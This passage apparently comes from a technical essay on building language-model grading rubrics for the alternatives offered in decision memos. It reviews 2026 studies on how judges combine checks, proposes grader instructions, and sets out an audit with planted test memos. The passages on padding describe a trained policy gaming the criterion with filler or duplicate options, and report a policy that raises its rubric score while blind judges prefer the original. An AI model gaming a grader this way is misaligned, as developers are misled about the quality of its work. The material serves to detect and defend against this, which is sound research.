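*MoReBench* also adjusts scores for length, because longer responses have more chances to meet criteria. In the GPT-oss, Claude 4 and Qwen3 families, the smallest model scored highest before the adjustment and the largest scored highest after it. Unlike a length adjustment, deducting points for each option does not penalise a fair description for being long.

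### How many questions to ask at once

Splitting a rubric, such as by asking the grader a separate question for each of the six tests, often makes grading less accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared grades from five language models with experts' grades in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. One method put the whole rubric in a single prompt, and another divided it into weighted subcriteria. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale, so 0.10 means a tenth of the scale.

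| Grader and task | Single rubric | Split criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, harmful responses | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harmful responses | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1, student essays | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, student essays | 0.136 | 0.180 |

Splitting increased the error for all five models on both tasks, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. Dev and colleagues had tuned the weights on artificial examples, which may explain some of the increase. The models are also old and did not reason before answering. For biology questions with a list of required items, checking one item at a time reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 0.175 to 0.148 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144, and both differences could be due to chance.

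Results for newer judges are also mixed. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judging an answer as a whole with judging its claims separately. Judging the whole answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate on one dataset and 1.75 to 7.0 points on another, where the answers were long lists. On a third, judging the claims separately was at least as accurate.

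The rule for combining the verdicts may matter more than splitting the criterion into checks. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each check wrongly fails 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten checks, while about 74% would pass if there were six. In one of their experiments, only 41% of faithful answers and news summaries passed all ten checks. When the judge read the same checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, 75% passed.

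An overall verdict still needs specific questions to support it. Asgari and colleagues also had judges grade security reports, some of which left out an important finding. Without a rubric, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every incomplete report. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that examples and added context tended to increase agreement between human and model graders, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it.

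A reasonable compromise is to make feasibility and real difference strict requirements and cover the other four tests in one judgement. The grader's instructions could read as follows.

1. List every course of action that the memo offers as an alternative to its recommendation. Treat entries as one option if no objective in the task separates them.
2. Give an option 0 if it breaks a limit in the task, or if the decision maker would still need the recommendation after choosing it.
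3. For every other option, read the advocate's case and estimate the chance that a competent person with the same facts would choose it.
4. Give the memo all, half or none of that value, depending on how well it treats the option. Consider whether it compares the option on the task's objectives, presents its best case, gives a realistic condition under which it would win and uses it to answer a serious objection. Quote the passages that support your judgement.
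5. Add the results, then subtract 0.02 for every entry, including copies and options worth 0.

Like ProRubric's groups, these instructions give no credit for merely naming an alternative. If a memo presents dual writing as a strawman, that option earns nothing and the 0.02 deduction still applies.

### Objections

The grader may lack relevant knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that a particular database cannot stream its changes to another cluster. An expert can add such facts to the rubric, but only the ones they think of. For specialised decisions, the developer will probably need experts to grade a sample of memos, and should not train on the criterion if the grader's scores often differ from theirs.

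Unusual but good options may get low marks because few people would choose them at first sight. Having the grader read the advocate's case before estimating seriousness should help. Keeping the deduction for each option small also helps, since an option with a 5% chance of being chosen still adds 0.03 to the score after the deduction. But the score doesn't account for how large an option's benefits might be, so it could have undervalued the strategy that a corporate team thought too crazy for its leaders. A developer who wants bold proposals may need a separate criterion for them.

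Near-copies of the recommendation are a more serious problem, because competent people might well choose them. Suppose a memo recommends replicating the database and switching on Saturday night, and lists switching on Sunday night as an alternative. If people are equally happy with either, each version gets half of the recommendation's 0.65. The copy would then add 0.305 after the charge, slightly more than dual writing. The merging step prevents this only if the grader notices that the day makes no difference. The grader could ask the agent which objective the change affects and by how much.

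A tidy list can also make a missing option harder to notice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a finding that splitting a task into fine-grained criteria can make it harder to detect what an answer has left out. One remedy is to have a separate model list the serious options from the facts of the case before anyone reads the memo. The grader can then check whether the memo omits any of them.

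Asgari and colleagues found that a general question about omissions can work. They added real security risks that the rubric's writers had not known about. When the rubric included a question about whether the report covered every other real weakness, the judge caught all the reports that missed these risks. When a model revised the rubric, it deleted that question as too vague, and the share caught fell to between 8% and 25%. But the judge could check reports against a complete inventory of the system, and no such inventory exists for the possible ways to move a database.

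### Auditing with planted memos

Before training, the developer can write memos that differ only in their alternatives and check whether the criterion ranks them correctly. With the invented numbers above, a grader that followed the instructions perfectly would give infeasible and irrelevant options 0, which would lower the padded memos' scores a little further.

| Planted memo | Expected score |
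|---|---|
| Dual writing, described fairly | 0.28 |
| The same option entered three times | 0.24 |
| Dual writing and five fillers | 0.18 |
| No alternatives | 0 |
| Dual writing as a strawman | −0.02 |
| Five fillers | −0.10 |

The set should cover many decisions, including some with no serious alternative, where a short list is correct. It should also include good memos that reach different conclusions. In a similar check, *MoReBench* had experts write strong arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics did not noticeably favour either side.

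The developer should report separately how many honest memos the criterion accepts and how many padded ones it catches. One of Asgari and colleagues' rubrics caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. It would have been 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, but 52% accurate, close to chance, on a balanced set.

The same paper gives a simple way to find which check is responsible for a rejection when a grader uses separate yes-or-no checks and rejects any answer that fails one. Each rejection counts as one point, split equally among the failed checks. If a padded memo fails the checks for feasibility and real difference, each check gets half a point of credit. If an honest memo fails only the check for the winning condition, that check gets a full point of blame. A check that gets a lot of blame and is never the only one to reject a padded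 memo is a good candidate for removal.

Developers should be wary of asking a model to tidy the rubric without labelled examples. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, models deleted 186 checks while reviewing rubrics. Of those checks, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to rejecting a correct report. Developers should therefore test each proposed change on the planted memos again.

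The audit has to continue during training, because the policy may find forms of padding that nobody planted. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions with both the training judge and a stronger one, and tracked the share of criteria that only the training judge passed. A developer could follow the same schedule for alternatives, and also track the number of options per memo and remove some of them to check how the score changes, since it should rise when the removed option is filler.

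Some of the judges should compare whole memos without seeing the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy can score higher on its rubric while judges who don't see the rubric prefer the original model. When the audit finds a new kind of padding, the developer can add an example of it to the planted set. Yang and colleagues keep a similar record of past attacks so that fixing one loophole does not reopen another.
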